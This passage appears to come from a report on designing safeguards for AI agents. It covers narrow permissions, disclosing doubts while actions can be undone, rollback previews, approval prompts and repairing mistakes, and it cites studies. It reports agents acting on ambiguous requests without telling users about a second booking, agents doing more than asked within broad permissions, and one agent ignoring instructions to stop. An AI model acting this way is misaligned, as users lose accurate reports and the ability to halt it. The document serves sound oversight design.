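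Permission can easily become broader than the user intended. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for some type of command. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any program. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. "Move these 200 files to the trash today" is therefore a safer permission than "You may delete old files".

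### Telling the user while she can still undo the action

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a rule that lets an agent act before it has resolved every doubt. Any request takes certain claims for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is only one such reservation. Under their rule, the agent may act only if each of these claims meets at least one condition:

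- the agent has seen that the claim is true;
- the user has settled the question;
- the agent tells the user about the doubt while she can still undo the action.

If the agent finds two reservations, it could cancel one and write, "There were two bookings under this name. I cancelled the one for 14 May, and you can restore it until midnight." Writing only "Done" would break the rule, even if the agent happened to choose the right booking.

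Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents notice such doubts. In one version, the search showed one reservation but gave a count of two matches, and cancellation was permanent. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead with the cancellation in more than half of their runs. When the search listed both reservations, only six did. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one without asking.

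The researchers then made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents. They stated in the tool's description that the agent could undo the action at any time, and they provided a restore tool. Several agents acted more often. For example, when a request named one clear reservation and then an ambiguous one, four agents acted on the ambiguous one 21 to 44 percentage points more often than before.

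The undo option didn't lead to much disclosure. When the search counted a second reservation without showing it, 12 of the 13 agents acted in at least some runs. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the other reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The researchers counted a final message as disclosure if it named both records or contained a word such as "two" or "another". This test may have missed some disclosures and included others too vague to help.

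The reversible test did not include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT models were careful when cancellation was permanent, but it is unknown whether they would act more often if it could be undone, or whether they would tell the user if they did.

For the email hold, the agent therefore shouldn't be responsible for sending the alert. If it alerts the user only half the time, and she catches 90% of the mistakes she is alerted to, she stops 45% of them. The expected loss rises to $2.20, and asking first is worthwhile again. The software that starts the hold can send the alert automatically, but it has no record of the agent's doubts, so a developer might require the agent to enter them in a field before each action.

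An agent can't tell the user about a doubt it doesn't have, however conscientious it is. When a search returned one reservation and gave no sign of another, the three newest Claude and GPT models cancelled that reservation in 93% to 100% of runs. A search tool that lists every match would help them more than an instruction to be open with the user.

### Showing what a rollback cannot reverse

Users may also overestimate what an undo will do. TaskVM, Yang and colleagues' interface for labeling an agent's steps by reversibility, shows a preview before a rollback. The preview lists the steps the software would restore and flags the effects it can't offset automatically. A lock symbol with an explanation marks anything irreversible. For example, if an agent has changed a briefing's date and announced the change to the team, the preview could list the calendar entry as restorable and warn that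 people may already have read the announcement.

In the 37-person study mentioned earlier, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat interface. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback a total of 17 times, while two people used the chat version's a total of four times. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks were in tasks that didn't call for an undo.

Participants evidently use a rollback more when they can see it, but the study doesn't show that they recover better. By the end of the task, their own corrections had produced the intended result in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. Because the study compared two complete interfaces, it can't separate the effect of the preview and lock symbols from that of TaskVM's other features.

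In a separate automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents restored it in none of their eight combined trials, because they had no rollback function. TaskVM took about twice as long as the slower of those agents to complete the full set of tasks.

### Wording an approval request

Some actions will still need approval. Hossain and colleagues based their most effective prompt on four principles: quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its overall effect, and let them check the evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising agents, adds that an interface should describe an undo's consequences as well as the command it runs.

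A request for the running shoes from the earlier example might read:

> You asked for "running shoes like my last pair, under €130, before Saturday".
>
> I'm ready to order one pair in size 42 for €120, plus €5 for delivery on Friday. Your last pair was a 42, but some reviewers say this model runs small.
>
> If they don't fit, you can return them within 14 days and get €125 back. You would pay €6 for postage. The sale ends tonight, so another size would then cost €150, and it wouldn't arrive by Saturday.
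>
> If you don't answer by 23:30, I won't order anything.
>
> [Order size 42] [Choose another size] [Don't order]

The request makes clear that a return will leave her without shoes for Saturday, which "Free returns within 14 days" would not. It also raises the one question she can probably answer better than the agent.

A request to send a message has to make clear that the recipient will keep what she learns:

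> You asked me to "send Amira the offer, but nothing about our lowest price".
>
> I'm ready to email offer.pdf to Amira Khan at Northfield, which is outside your company. I made the file from your internal price sheet. It gives a price of $10,400 and a delivery date of 3 March.
>
> You can stop the email for 30 seconds after you approve it. After that, I can't take it back. I could send a correction, but Amira would still know the original price.
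>
> If you don't answer, the email will stay in your drafts.
>
> [Open the file] [Send] [Keep as a draft]

The last sentence about Amira follows the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) to say plainly when an action can't be undone and to offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up message.

The software should take the recipient, file and price from the pending action itself, because an agent that has made a mistake may repeat it in its description. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a program that traced where each file's contents came from detected 107 of 120 violations of the user's instructions. A confident but incomplete summary could falsely reassure the user, so the request includes a button to open the file. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the prompt, the same number as with an ordinary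 log.

### After a mistake

Suppose an agent is arranging a client's visit for 13 May but has used 12 May throughout. It discovers the error at 14:00 on 2 May:

| What the agent has done | What the user can still do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Queued an email to the caterer | stop it | 14:20 today |
| Booked a hotel room | cancel free of charge | 18:00 today |
| Booked the client's flight | cancel free of charge | 09:30 tomorrow |
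| Changed the date in a shared plan | correct it | 30 days, through version history |
| Sent the client an invitation | send a correction | before she makes plans around it |

A sensible order of steps is:

1. Stop. The software should halt the agent and freeze the queued email, so that the hold doesn't run out during the repair. The stop button must work even if the model ignores instructions, as Summer Yue's agent did. TaskVM also discards any action that the agent proposed before the user paused it and revised the task, though it can't call back one that has already gone out.

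2. Tell the user. The agent should report the wrong date at once, with the table's deadlines, and not wait until it has tidied up. She may know something that changes the plan, such as that the client could come on the 12th after all.

3. Use the shortest window first. The hotel's deadline comes before the airline's, but people's reactions count as deadlines too. The client may be arranging her week around the invitation, so her correction should probably go out before the agent deals with the hotel. If rooms are scarce, the agent should secure one for the 13th before it cancels the other.

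4. Preserve later work. A colleague may have added a list of guests to the shared plan since the agent changed the date. The agent should correct the date alone and leave the list in place. TaskVM likewise keeps the completed steps that are still valid and plans only the affected ones again.

5. Correct third parties. The client needs the right date and a clear statement that the earlier one was wrong. This correction is itself a message that nobody can take back, so the user should approve it. If other people have received the date from the client, the agent can't reach them and may have to ask her to pass the correction on.

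*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier that affected people can use to dispute it, and keeping the evidence long enough for them to discover a problem. These people should not need access to the user's agent to get a record corrected. If the client has already paid for a train on the 12th, she could reply with the identifier from the invitation. The user could then see where the wrong date came from and decide whether to pay for the ticket.
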